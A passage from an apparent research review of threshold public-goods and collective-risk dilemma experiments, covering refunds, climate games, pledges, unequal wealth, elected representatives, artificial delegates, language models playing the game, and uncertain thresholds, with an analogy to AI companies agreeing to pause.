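The refund made no significant difference at the lowest threshold, where students had little to lose. At the two higher thresholds, it raised both contributions and success. With a threshold of 75, groups without a refund gave between 2 and 31 tokens in the last five rounds, while groups with a refund gave between 66 and 76.

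However, many of the groups with a refund stayed just below the target. As Cadsby and Maynes explain, a refund doesn't stop people from trying to get away with giving less. Without a refund, this behaviour frightens the others into giving nothing. A refund keeps them trying because they get their contributions back if the group fails again. A larger reward then raises contributions only slightly, but the increase is often enough for the group to reach the target.

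Being free to give any amount also helped, as it let students aim for an obvious equal share, such as 5 tokens each towards 50, which an all-or-nothing rule does not allow. Even so, groups under identical rules could have very different results. With a threshold of 50, a reward of 30 and no refund, one group succeeded in 11 of 25 rounds and another in only one. Two of the ten students in the second group gave almost nothing throughout.

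These results also help explain an earlier experiment. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) had groups of four contribute towards provision points of 108, 216 or 248 tokens, and contributions beyond the provision point bought more of the good. The height of the provision point seemed to make no difference by the later rounds without a refund, but with one, groups succeeded much more often at the middle level and especially at the highest. Cadsby and Maynes point out that each player's net gain from just meeting the target rose with the provision point, from 5.4 to 10.8 to 12.4. This larger gain probably offset the greater risk when there was no refund, whereas a refund removed the risk and left the larger gain in place.

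Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem directly, and List and Lucking-Reiley report that the groups in that experiment provided the good efficiently, as predicted. Every group had a refund, so the experiment cannot isolate the refund's effect. Several groups also played side by side and could compare their totals after each round. Cadsby and Maynes ran one group at a time to avoid the rivalry this might create.

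List and Lucking-Reiley conclude that refunds raise giving when people can choose how much to give, citing Croson and Marks's 2000 survey of threshold experiments. For yes-or-no choices, they say that both Dawes and colleagues and a 1989 experiment by Rapoport and Eshed-Levy found higher contributions with a refund, though they note that the difference Dawes and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

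In 1998 Alex Tabarrok proposed going further than a refund. An entrepreneur would pay a bonus to everyone who had signed up if the project failed, and take a profit if it succeeded. People would then have a reason to sign up even if they expected failure. In later laboratory tests, groups offered such a bonus met their targets more often than groups offered only a refund.

### A test with real donors

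List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds outside the laboratory by writing to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a new university research centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The letters said the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and half of them promised a refund if the group fell short.

The refund raised total giving by 21%, from $2,492 to $3,017. About as many people gave with a refund (91) as without one (92), so the increase came from larger gifts. With or without a refund, only the groups that needed to raise just $1,000 reached the target for their computer. The comparison may understate what a refund can do, because donors without one were told that their money would go to the centre's other expenses if the target was missed, so they did not face a complete loss.

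Money already in hand had a much larger effect. Raising it from 10% to 67% of the price increased donations more than fivefold, from $581 to $3,260. In the five-company game, an early commitment to pause works similarly, by reducing what the others still have to supply.

### Restraint that cannot be returned

Unlike money, the months a company loses while its rivals keep working can't be refunded. A company that pauses, waits for others to join and then gives up avoids only the rest of the pause. Suppose that stopping early limits its loss to a quarter of the loss from a full pause, or 0.05 instead of 0.2. If three of five companies are needed, the tipping point for the chance of each rival pausing then falls from 0.24 to about 0.11. That is a real improvement, but companies that put this chance at 10% would still all race.

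To get the full effect of a refund, a company would have to keep working until enough others had committed to pausing. It could promise to pause once two rivals had made the same promise, and it would lose nothing if they never did. But it would still be tempted to free-ride on the others' restraint.

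## How often do groups avert a shared loss when they know how much is needed?

In a collective-risk dilemma, players get no refunds, and if their group misses the target, they may also lose what they kept. Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008).

In the experiment, 180 students played in 30 groups of six. Each student started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. After each round, they saw what the others had given. The target was €120, and if a group reached it, the common account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If a group missed the target, the risk r of losing all remaining money was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

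Five of the ten groups succeeded when the risk of loss was 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. The five that failed at 90% came close. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that a narrow miss is the worst possible result. If six players give an average of €19 each, the group falls short at €114 and each player can expect to keep €2.10, compared with €4 if nobody had given anything.

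### What each player stands to gain

If every player gives an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives, each keeps €40 with probability 1 − r. The table compares these outcomes. It also shows a player's expected payoff after giving €20 in a group that misses the target, and the most a player could give in any equilibrium.

| Risk r | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives | Gave €20, target missed | Most a player would give |
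|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 | €4 |

The break-even risk is therefore 50%. Players earn more on average by meeting the target together when the risk is higher, and by keeping their money and risking the loss when it is lower. Missing the target was not a mistake for the groups facing a 10% risk, although they wasted whatever they gave.

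When the risk of loss is exactly 50%, a certain €20 is worth as much on average as an even chance of €40 or nothing. A cautious player would prefer the certain €20, but risks giving €20 in a group that falls short and ending up €10 worse off on average than someone who gave nothing.

*The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) gives the general condition for a successful equilibrium. The group must meet the target exactly, and nobody may pay more than they would expect to lose if the group missed it, which here is r × €40. At a risk of 10%, six players would give at most €24 between them, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. At 50%, each player would give at most €20, which adds up to exactly the €120 target, so the group can succeed only with an equal split. At 90%, many splits are possible. For example, four players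 could give €30 each while the other two gave nothing, because each of the four would still prefer keeping €10 to the €4 they could expect by giving nothing and letting the group miss the target.

When the risk of loss is 90%, it is an equilibrium for all players to give their share, because every contribution is needed. A player who withheld the last €2 would have €22 instead of €20, but only a one-in-ten chance of keeping it. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to give, because a single player can contribute at most €40, which would leave the group €80 short.

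### Why half the groups failed at 90%

At this risk, the fear that a contribution will be wasted is a weak reason to keep money, because a wasted €20 costs a player only €2 on average. The temptation to let others pay is stronger, but it depends on how much time is left.

Suppose a group needs €12 in the last round and each player has €22. If everyone gives €2, they finish with €20 each. A player who gives nothing finishes with €22 if somebody else covers the gap, but with only €2.20 on average if nobody does. Giving nothing therefore leaves the player better off on average only if the chance that someone will cover the gap is above about 90%.

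In earlier rounds, the others still have time to make up the difference. Six players can give up to €24 a round, so a group with an empty account after five rounds can still reach €120, but only if every player gives the maximum in every remaining round. One player can therefore wait at the start with little risk, but waiting becomes dangerous if several players do it.

In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, even the successful groups were below the equal-share pace for most of the game and caught up in the last rounds. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that either free-riding or fear of a wasted contribution could explain such delays.

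Players may also refuse to make up the shortfall when someone has given too little, even when refusing costs them money. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) note in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* that researchers often attribute failures to players feeling betrayed in this way. A group can then miss its target even though every member would have been better off paying a little more.

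### Later groups did much better

Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% condition with visitors to a fair in Barcelona. They kept the €40, the ten rounds and the €120 target, and all 24 groups succeeded. If both experiments had the same underlying success rate, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times.

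In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game in Bonn, mostly with students. Each player had 40 tokens worth €10 in total. If their group missed the target, players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, instead of having a 90% chance of losing all of it. The two losses are equal on average, but the certain loss left players no chance of keeping everything. Fifteen of 17 groups reached the target of 120 tokens, and the lowest total was 116.

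Luo and colleagues set out to test whether an unrelated danger makes people less willing to contribute. In two further conditions, players faced a 20% chance of losing everything even if they met the target. In one of these, they also received higher payouts to offset the extra risk. Success rates barely changed, with 15 of 17 groups succeeding in one condition and 17 of 18 in the other.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell gave players in Australia $40 each and a known target of $120. As before, groups that missed the target faced a certain 90% loss. Nine of ten groups succeeded, and the tenth gave less than $100. Players could also announce non-binding pledges, which may have helped.

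At a risk of 50%, Terrucha and colleagues got a very different result from the original experiment. They recruited players online, put them in groups of four and set a target of 80 tokens, half of what each group had. Of the 44 groups whose members made their own choices each round, 37 reached the target in their first game.

| Experiment | Players per group | If the target is missed | Groups that met it |
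|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 6 | 90% chance of losing everything | 5 of 10 |
| Vicens and colleagues | 6 | 90% chance of losing everything | 24 of 24 |
| Luo and colleagues | 6 | Certain loss of 90% | 15 of 17 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 6 | Certain loss of 90% | 9 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 6 | 50% chance of losing everything | 1 of 10 |
| Terrucha and colleagues | 4 | 50% chance of losing everything | 37 of 44 |

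Success rates vary across studies. At an expected loss of 90%, 48 of 51 groups succeeded in the three later experiments, compared with half in the first. Neither the size of the stakes nor the use of students explains the difference. The groups in Barcelona played for the same €40 as those in the first experiment, the groups in Bonn played for a quarter of that, and students did well in Bonn.

Luo and colleagues suggest that their players may have given more because the money bought real emission certificates, but contributions in the original experiment also went to a climate cause. All three later experiments displayed running totals, which make it easier for players to notice that their group is falling behind, but none tested the effect of this display separately.

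Terrucha and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the result at 50%. They used smaller groups and did not present the game as a climate problem. Half of the groups could give 1 or 3 tokens a round as well as 0, 2 or 4, so a reluctant player could give a little without provoking the others by giving nothing. Of the groups with these extra options, 20 of 22 succeeded, compared with 17 of 22 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a 50% risk, players earn the same on average whether the group succeeds or everyone gives nothing, so small differences in caution or trust may have a large effect.

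When Terrucha and colleagues asked the same groups, without warning, to play again, those that had missed the target the first time were less likely to succeed than those that had reached it.

### What happens when the risk changes

The effect of risk is easier to see within one experiment, where the rules and the pool of players stay the same. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people in Spain play once a day for 28 days. Each day, every player joined a new group of six, received 100 points and chose once how much to give towards a target of 300. Unlike Milinski and colleagues' players, they could not make up for a slow start.

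Participants faced a 90% risk for 14 days and a 60% risk for the other 14, and about half started with the higher risk. If the group succeeds with equal shares, each player gives 50 points and keeps 50. If nobody gives, a player can expect to keep 10 points at the 90% risk and 40 at the 60% risk, so success is better at both risks, but by much less at 60%.

Groups met the target 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% at the lower. Players contributed an average of 52.2 points at the higher risk and 48.0 at the lower. This small difference had a large effect on success because groups needed 50 points per player, which falls between the two averages.

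Earlier experience also mattered. At the 90% risk, participants who had started there met the target 82% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had first spent two weeks at 60%. Contributions quickly reached the other session's level when the risk rose, but declined slowly, by about a third of a point a day, when it fell. Each order was tested in a separate session, one in June and one in September 2018, so differences between the participants may explain part of these results.

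Szekely and colleagues attribute the slow decline to social norms, which they define as rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to think that everyone should. To separate these two expectations, they asked participants how much they would give in each of four hypothetical groups, then paid them according to their answer for the group that matched their real one.

| | Most others think everyone should give less than 50 | Most others think everyone should give at least 50 |
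|---|---|---|
| Most others give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most others give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Other players' opinions had a larger effect than their contributions, although opinions alone could not bring a group closer to its target. But about a quarter of participants gave less when they expected others to give more, so telling people that most others are contributing could discourage some of them.

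Norms were also stronger at the higher risk. Participants agreed more closely about what others would and should do, and their predictions were more accurate. On the last day, they could pay to punish others, although no rounds remained in which they could benefit from better behaviour. They punished people who had given less than 50 points much more heavily than those who had given 50 or more. This suggests that they saw giving an equal share as an obligation as well as a way to protect their own points.

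### Small groups and large ones

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, predict that high risk and small groups favour cooperation. Like Chen and colleagues, they model a population in which higher-earning behaviour spreads. The outcome depends on the cost divided by the risk, r, so halving the risk has the same effect as doubling the cost. In one example, three of six players must each pay a tenth of what they own, and cooperation can last only if r is above about 29%. As the risk rises further, more players pay and the tipping point falls. In a population of 50, random events and mistakes can push the population past the tipping point, so at high risk most players cooperate most of the time, however many cooperate at first. Larger groups do worse whether the number of contributors needed stays fixed or grows in proportion to the group. Santos and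 Pacheco therefore suggest that several regional climate agreements might work better than one world summit, though they acknowledge that real countries have more information than the model's players and more than two options.

In a later model, a bad start is harder to escape. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let both the cost of contributing and the risk of loss rise when fewer players contribute. They found that a state in which nobody contributes, and cost and risk are at their maximum, is always stable, even when states in which many players contribute are stable too.

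There is little experimental evidence on group size. *Reducing the bystander effect via decreasing group size* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs with groups of 20 when missing the target carried a 50% risk of loss. Each player had 20 points and could give 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. To reach the target, players had to give an average of 10 points each. Half of the 40 pairs succeeded, but none of the four groups of 20 did. Players gave 8.8 points on average in pairs and 5.4 in the large groups, where the most common choice in a round was to give nothing.

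Four groups is a small sample, and only 80 students took part. Since they filled 160 places, each apparently played in both a pair and a large group, so experience of one game may have affected the other. The risk was also exactly at the break-even point, where a player could expect to keep 10 points whether nobody gave anything or everyone gave an equal share. The large groups did worse than that, since a player who gave 5.4 points could expect to keep 7.3.

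Jiang and colleagues also simulated players who copy successful strategies. The failure rate jumped from about 10% in groups of five to about 70% in groups of seven, and reached 100% in groups of about 19. The researchers present the students' choices as confirming the model, but they compared students facing a 50% risk with simulated players facing a 90% risk. The sharp jump between groups of five and seven therefore comes from the model, and no experiment has confirmed it.

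Hilbe and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. At some levels of risk above 50%, pairs almost always reached the target, while groups of 12 usually failed. More rounds narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

### Giving early or waiting

More rounds can help because they let players test one another with small contributions. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that two parties who distrust each other should divide a large contribution into small ones, so that each risks little before seeing whether the other reciprocates.

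Hilbe and colleagues studied this idea in a game with two players and two rounds. The game is equivalent to one in which each player has €40, the target is €40, and each can give €0 or €20 per round. Giving €20 in the first round persuades a conditional cooperator, who gives in the second round only if the other player has already given. But it is wasted on a player who gives in the second round only if the other has not, since that player would have given anyway.

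When the risk was moderately above 50%, early givers became the most common type, because they gained from meeting conditional cooperators. As the risk approached 100%, contributions became twice as common in the second round as in the first. A player facing an almost certain loss has a strong reason to contribute at the last moment, which gives the other player a reason to wait. Having two rounds in which to give raised average earnings most at intermediate risks. Players also earned least at those risks, because missing the target was already costly but the risk was still too low to make most of them contribute.

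The late surge in Milinski and colleagues' groups fits this prediction for high risk. Under the same rules, however, the groups in Barcelona gave more than the equal-share pace of €12 a round from the start, reached the target early and then stopped. In Bonn, groups began slightly below that pace, with about 11 tokens in the first round, and contributed steadily. Jiang and colleagues' successful pairs also kept close to the equal-share pace, while the pairs that failed were clearly behind by the second round.

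Early giving therefore often accompanies success, but it may not cause it. People who are willing to contribute will tend to give both early and late, and a group with several such members would probably succeed anyway. To test whether early giving causes success, an experimenter would have to decide which groups start early, and none of these experiments did so.

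## What do promises, unequal wealth and representatives change?

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) controlled how their groups started in order to make some players richer than others. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six and kept the original climate game's ten rounds, €40 per player and €120 target, with a 50% risk of loss.

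A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players entered the fourth round with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. The rich players were meant to represent countries that owe part of their wealth to past emissions. After the three rounds, every group had €36 in the common account and needed another €84.

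Half the groups of each kind could also make pledges. After the third round, players announced how much they would give over the remaining seven rounds, and everyone saw the six figures and whether they added up to enough. After the seventh round, they could announce a new figure for the last three. Everyone knew the pledges were not binding.

| Groups that met the target | No pledges | Pledges |
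|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that inequality makes success harder and that communication "dramatically" increases success. Ten groups per condition are too few to support such a strong claim. Even if inequality made no difference, a gap as large as five successes versus two would occur by chance about one time in three. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. If pledges made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

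### Why a promise can hold without enforcement

Suppose all six players in an equal group pledge €14 each, a sixth of what the group still needs, and believe one another. A player who pays finishes with €20. A player who pays nothing more has €34 left, but the group stops at €106 and the player has only a 50% chance of keeping that money, so the expected payoff is €17. Skipping just the last €2 is worse, because a 50% chance of keeping €22 is worth €11. Since the group misses the target if any player falls short, keeping the promise is in each player's own interest. This works only if the players know the target, because otherwise they can't tell whether their full contribution is needed.

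The promise is less secure if the others can make up the shortfall when someone breaks it. At the start of the fourth round, each player would still do better by giving €16 and succeeding than by letting the group fail. If one player announced only €4 and refused to give more, the other five might therefore give €80 between them to reach the target. Players can use pledges to bargain for a smaller share as well as to reassure the others.

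On average, Tavoni and colleagues' players kept their word. The unequal groups pledged an average of €71 for the last seven rounds and gave €72. But they needed €84, so the average pledge was already too small. These averages combine groups that reached the target with groups that fell well short. For every €10 by which a player's contributions differed from their first pledge, the player was about 40 percentage points less likely to be in a successful group. This does not prove that keeping promises caused success, because a player who sees that the group is likely to miss the target has good reason to stop paying.

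In Tavoni and colleagues' game, players could announce only their own figures. The groups that van de Kragt and colleagues allowed to talk could agree on exactly who would contribute, and these groups never failed. Naming the contributors also made participants feel less at risk and less conflicted about what they ought to do. But an exact list has no spare members, so the group falls short if anyone on it doesn't contribute. If each person is 95% reliable, everyone on a list of three contributes 86% of the time, compared with only 60% for a list of ten. Van de Kragt and colleagues likewise expected unreasonable members to cause more trouble in larger groups, though they thought that groups could adapt.

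### Talk that contains no promises

Even much more limited communication seems to help. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, studied 351 students in Kunming, China, who played in groups of 3, 7 or 11 at a 50% risk. Between rounds, players in some groups answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to give more. They saw only the majority's answers, and nobody could say what they planned to give.

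| Players per group | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% of 11 groups | over 90% of 10 groups |
| 7 | over 30% of 8 groups | about 60% of 8 groups |
| 11 | about 10% of 8 groups | about 20% of 8 groups |

The last row presumably compares one successful group with two, so it is weak evidence on whether communication helps in groups of 11. The decline with group size is clearer and appears both with and without the questions.

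Among the groups that failed, those without communication started slightly behind and then gave up, while those with it kept contributing and usually ended just short of the threshold. Wang and colleagues credit communication with keeping willing contributors hopeful, and found that habitual free-riders ignored it. However, continuing to contribute hurt the groups that narrowly missed, because a near miss leaves players worse off than giving nothing.

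### Who pays when some players are richer

In Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups, splitting the €84 still needed equally would have left each rich player with €26 and each poor player with €14. If nobody gave more, each rich player could expect €20 and each poor player €14, so the poor gained nothing on average from an equal split. For both sides to gain, each rich player had to give more than each poor player but less than €20, which would have left everyone with the same amount.

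The successful groups came close to full equality. Rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game, including the first three rounds. In the groups that failed, the rich gave €12.83 and the poor gave €18.17, €12 of which the computer had taken. The groups already differed in the fourth round, the first in which players had a choice. Rich players gave €3.17 on average in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed.

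Inequality seems to have made it harder for players to agree on how to split the contributions, but it doesn't seem to have made them less willing to give. Ten of the 12 unequal groups that failed collected more than €70, compared with two of the eight equal groups that failed. Most of those equal groups had in effect stopped contributing early and accepted the gamble, so they wasted less money. After the game, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich players agreed that the rich should have contributed more in the free rounds.

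*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 240 adults recruited online. Each group of four had two players with £20 and two with £10. The group had to collect £30, half its total wealth, or face a 50% risk of losing the money its players had kept. Poorer players consistently gave a larger share of their money than richer ones, which widened the gap between them, above all in the groups that succeeded. It made little difference whether players had earned their starting sums in an arithmetic task or won them in a lottery.

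At a 50% risk, a player who cares only about average earnings should give no more than half of what they have. That is £10 for a rich player and £5 for a poor one, so two of each would give exactly the £30 target. Whenever a group just met the target and the rich gave less than half, the poor must have given more than they should have by this standard.

Before the game, Malthouse and colleagues asked players what each side ought to give. The amounts they called fair were too small to reach the target. The researchers had just made the players work out that success required £7.50 each on average, which is 75% of a poor player's money and 37.5% of a rich player's. Working this out may have nudged some of them towards equal sums.

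The two experiments created inequality in different ways. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, the poor players had visibly paid €12 each while the rich paid nothing. This gave the poor a claim on the rich that poor players in Malthouse and colleagues' experiment did not have.

### Targets along the way

Rich players may also give more when a loss threatens sooner. Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011), in *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor*, gave groups of rich and poor players an intermediate target, with its own risk of loss, as well as a final one. The rich were then willing to make up for what the poor did not give. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* (2011), rich countries might do the same if negotiators kept in mind the damage expected over the next twenty years or so. An early target shortens the time a player can wait at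 little risk, so some players become pivotal well before the last round.

Teams within a group can also have their own targets. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested groups of nine students who needed €180 between them and faced a 90% risk. They divided some groups into three teams and paid each member up to €8 if their team reached or came close to €60, whether or not all nine succeeded. The divided groups gave significantly more than the undivided ones and, on average, exceeded the overall target. Part of the reason is that contributing was cheaper, since a player who gave €20 could get €8 back.

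In another version, a team could vote to fine one of the other teams. Groups used this power about nine times in ten rounds, and it had almost no effect on contributions. Every member of a fined team had to pay, including those who had contributed their share, and Milinski and Marotzke report that these players then gave less.

### Representatives who answer to voters

All these players decided for themselves and with their own money, whereas in the negotiations that the game imitates, ministers and officials decide for others. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, studied this difference with 630 students from five German universities. Some played in the usual groups of six and others in groups of 18. A third set played in groups of 18 divided into six "countries" of three people, where one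 member controlled all three endowments while the other two watched.

The risk was 90%, and each group played three games in a row. The computer picked the first representatives at random. After the first and second games, each country voted on whether to keep its representative, and in most groups the candidates wrote short election pledges that only their own country could read.

| Groups that met the target, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
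|---|---|---|---|
| 6 players deciding for themselves | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 18 players deciding for themselves | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first game gives the cleanest comparison because nobody had yet won an election. Although roles were assigned at random, representatives gave significantly less per person than players who decided for themselves, and this is unlikely to be luck. The difference between nine successes and five could be due to chance.

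Elections then favoured representatives who gave little. Those who kept their seats after the first game had given significantly less than those who lost them. After the second game, candidates who promised to give less than others, or less than an equal share, won disproportionately often. Representatives generally kept these promises, which made the group's task harder because the promises were made to people who would profit from a low contribution. In Tavoni and colleagues' game, players had instead made promises to the people who would suffer if they broke them.

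Milinski and colleagues call the low contributors extortioners. In their model, an extortioner gives less than the others but bases the amount on what they give, so the others still do best by reaching the target. Suppose one of six players always gives half of what the other five gave on average in the previous round. Ignoring the first round, the five must each give about €21.80 to reach the target, and the extortioner gives €10.90. The five keep €18.20 each, compared with the €4 they could expect if nobody gave anything, and the extortioner keeps €29.10. At a 50% risk the same strategy would fail, because the five could expect €20 each by giving nothing, so a higher risk leaves more room for extortion.

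Fair players, those who gave at least an equal share, fully covered the others' shortfall in 73 of the 135 games. They also increased their contributions from one game to the next, while low contributors did not. This fits the theory, but it also fits free-riding by people who hope others will contribute. Low contributors earned more than the rest of their group, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because everyone in a group shares the same outcome and whoever gives less keeps more. In groups of 18, Milinski and colleagues found no significant sign that fair players covered the shortfall.

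### Artificial delegates and language models

A player can also hand the decision to a program. In the experiment in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six facing a 90% risk succeeded more often when their members did so. A program fixed in advance works as a commitment because its owner cannot cut contributions in anger after seeing somebody else give nothing.

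The later online experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, with groups of four and a 50% risk, was less encouraging. In 44 groups, people chose their contributions each round. Another 71 groups set up programs before the game, with rules for responding to the others' average contribution and to the running total. The programs contributed in more rounds than people did, but they did not raise success rates. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, groups using programs succeeded significantly less often than groups without them. Totals also varied more among groups using programs. With three contribution options, these groups collected 92 tokens on average in the first game, above the target of 80. In a second game they averaged almost exactly 80, and some groups fell short.

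Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had found more reason for hope in a theoretical model, described in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024). They simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies but make mistakes, with a 90% risk of loss if a group misses the threshold. Players without a delegate can make a mistake in any round, while those with one can do so only beforehand, when they choose or program it. Choosing a ready-made delegate led to more success than playing directly at error rates up to about 45%, but programming one's own was better than playing directly only up to about 16%. The comparison assumes the same error rate in each case, but real people may make more mistakes when they write rules for ten rounds in advance than when they choose one contribution at a time.

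Language models need no such rules, since they can read the history and make a new choice each round. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in the six-player game. These were the kind of model a business might run in large numbers, not the companies' strongest. Six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certain loss. An equal share was 20 of each player's 40 units.

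| Model | Units given at zero risk | Games that met the target, all risks | Average units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Players would have kept 25.5 units on average if they had made the best joint choice at each level of risk. All the models except Grok contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero, whereas none of the human groups in the original experiment met the target at a 10% risk. Grok kept contributing long after its groups had met the target. Qwen contributed its share for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost always missed the target.

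The models' contributions depended on the instructions. The standard instructions did not state the player's goal and said that the group "must" reach the target. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff counted, Claude Haiku and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave a full share at 10% risk, where contributing lowers a player's expected payoff. Under these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

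A single unreliable member could make a group miss the target if the others gave only their share. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but five copies with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok, which tended to give more than their share, could make up the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when players copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least spread, as it did in the students' elections. At a 90% risk, these groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, the model that gave exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk.

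### From students to firms and states

Most of the human players were students. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, 60% of them studied economics or business and 88% had already taken part in at least three experiments. But success rates stayed nearly the same when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with volunteers from northern China and with people from 33 nations. None of these researchers tested executives or diplomats.

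A player's position may matter more than who the player is. Students who acted for two others gave less than students who acted for themselves, and a chief executive or minister answers to many more than two people. Individuals' success rates may therefore overstate how often firms and states would succeed. The representatives' groups improved with practice, but they received new money for every game, and a firm or state that suffers a lasting loss may not get a second attempt.

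Other differences could instead make pledges between firms or between governments firmer than any in the laboratory. The players were anonymous, so breaking a promise had no consequences for them once the session ended. Firms and governments have reputations to protect, and they can sign contracts and treaties. Their pledges might not be firmer, though, if they have also promised shareholders or voters to give up less than their rivals.

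The researchers disagree about how far their results apply outside the laboratory. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution, because climate change has no precisely known threshold and its losses will fall unevenly. Milinski and Marotzke describe their results as a proof of principle that other influences may alter in practice. In 2011, Milinski told the Max Planck Society that it "could be a huge mistake" to dismiss the findings. Success rates are the least suitable results to apply elsewhere, since they differ widely even between groups of students playing under nearly the same rules. The effect of acting for others is more suitable, because chance decided who became a representative. However, the experiment needs repeating with larger constituencies and with people who represent others for a living.

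## What happens when nobody knows how much restraint is enough?

The groups in the climate games knew their exact target, but real groups seldom do. Fisheries managers can't say exactly how far a stock can shrink before it collapses. One widely discussed estimate of the carbon dioxide concentration that would endanger the large polar ice sheets ranges from 350 to 550 parts per million. Groups may also not know how much damage they would suffer if they crossed the threshold. They cope well when only the damage is uncertain, but do much worse when they don't know where the threshold is.

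### Uncertain damage and an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the two separately with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each group played once, and the instructions did not mention the climate. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither was binding.

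A group could reach only 100 with cheap chips, so it needed some expensive ones to reach 150. If each of the ten students bought 15 chips, they each paid €6 and nobody lost the €15. If one of them bought 14 instead, that student would save €1 but lose €15.05.

In a second condition, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and a computerised spinning wheel determined the amount after the game. This barely changes the calculation, because even €10 is far more than the price of a chip. In a third condition, the loss was €15 but the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The fourth combined both kinds of uncertainty. Ten groups played under each condition.

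| Condition | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed when everything was known, one student had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups failed. Sixteen of them bought 100 chips or fewer, which left them no chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had chances of 7%, 9%, 14% and 20%, but lost when the wheel was spun.

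Students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others, then bought about half as much. A promise to help reach a known target is usually worth keeping, as the groups with pledges showed. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought less than they had pledged. The same researchers later published the students' explanations, which fit this change. With a known threshold, 71% said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would do or to build trust. With an uncertain one, 66% said they had pledged mainly to get others to buy more, and 41% did not trust the others' pledges at all.

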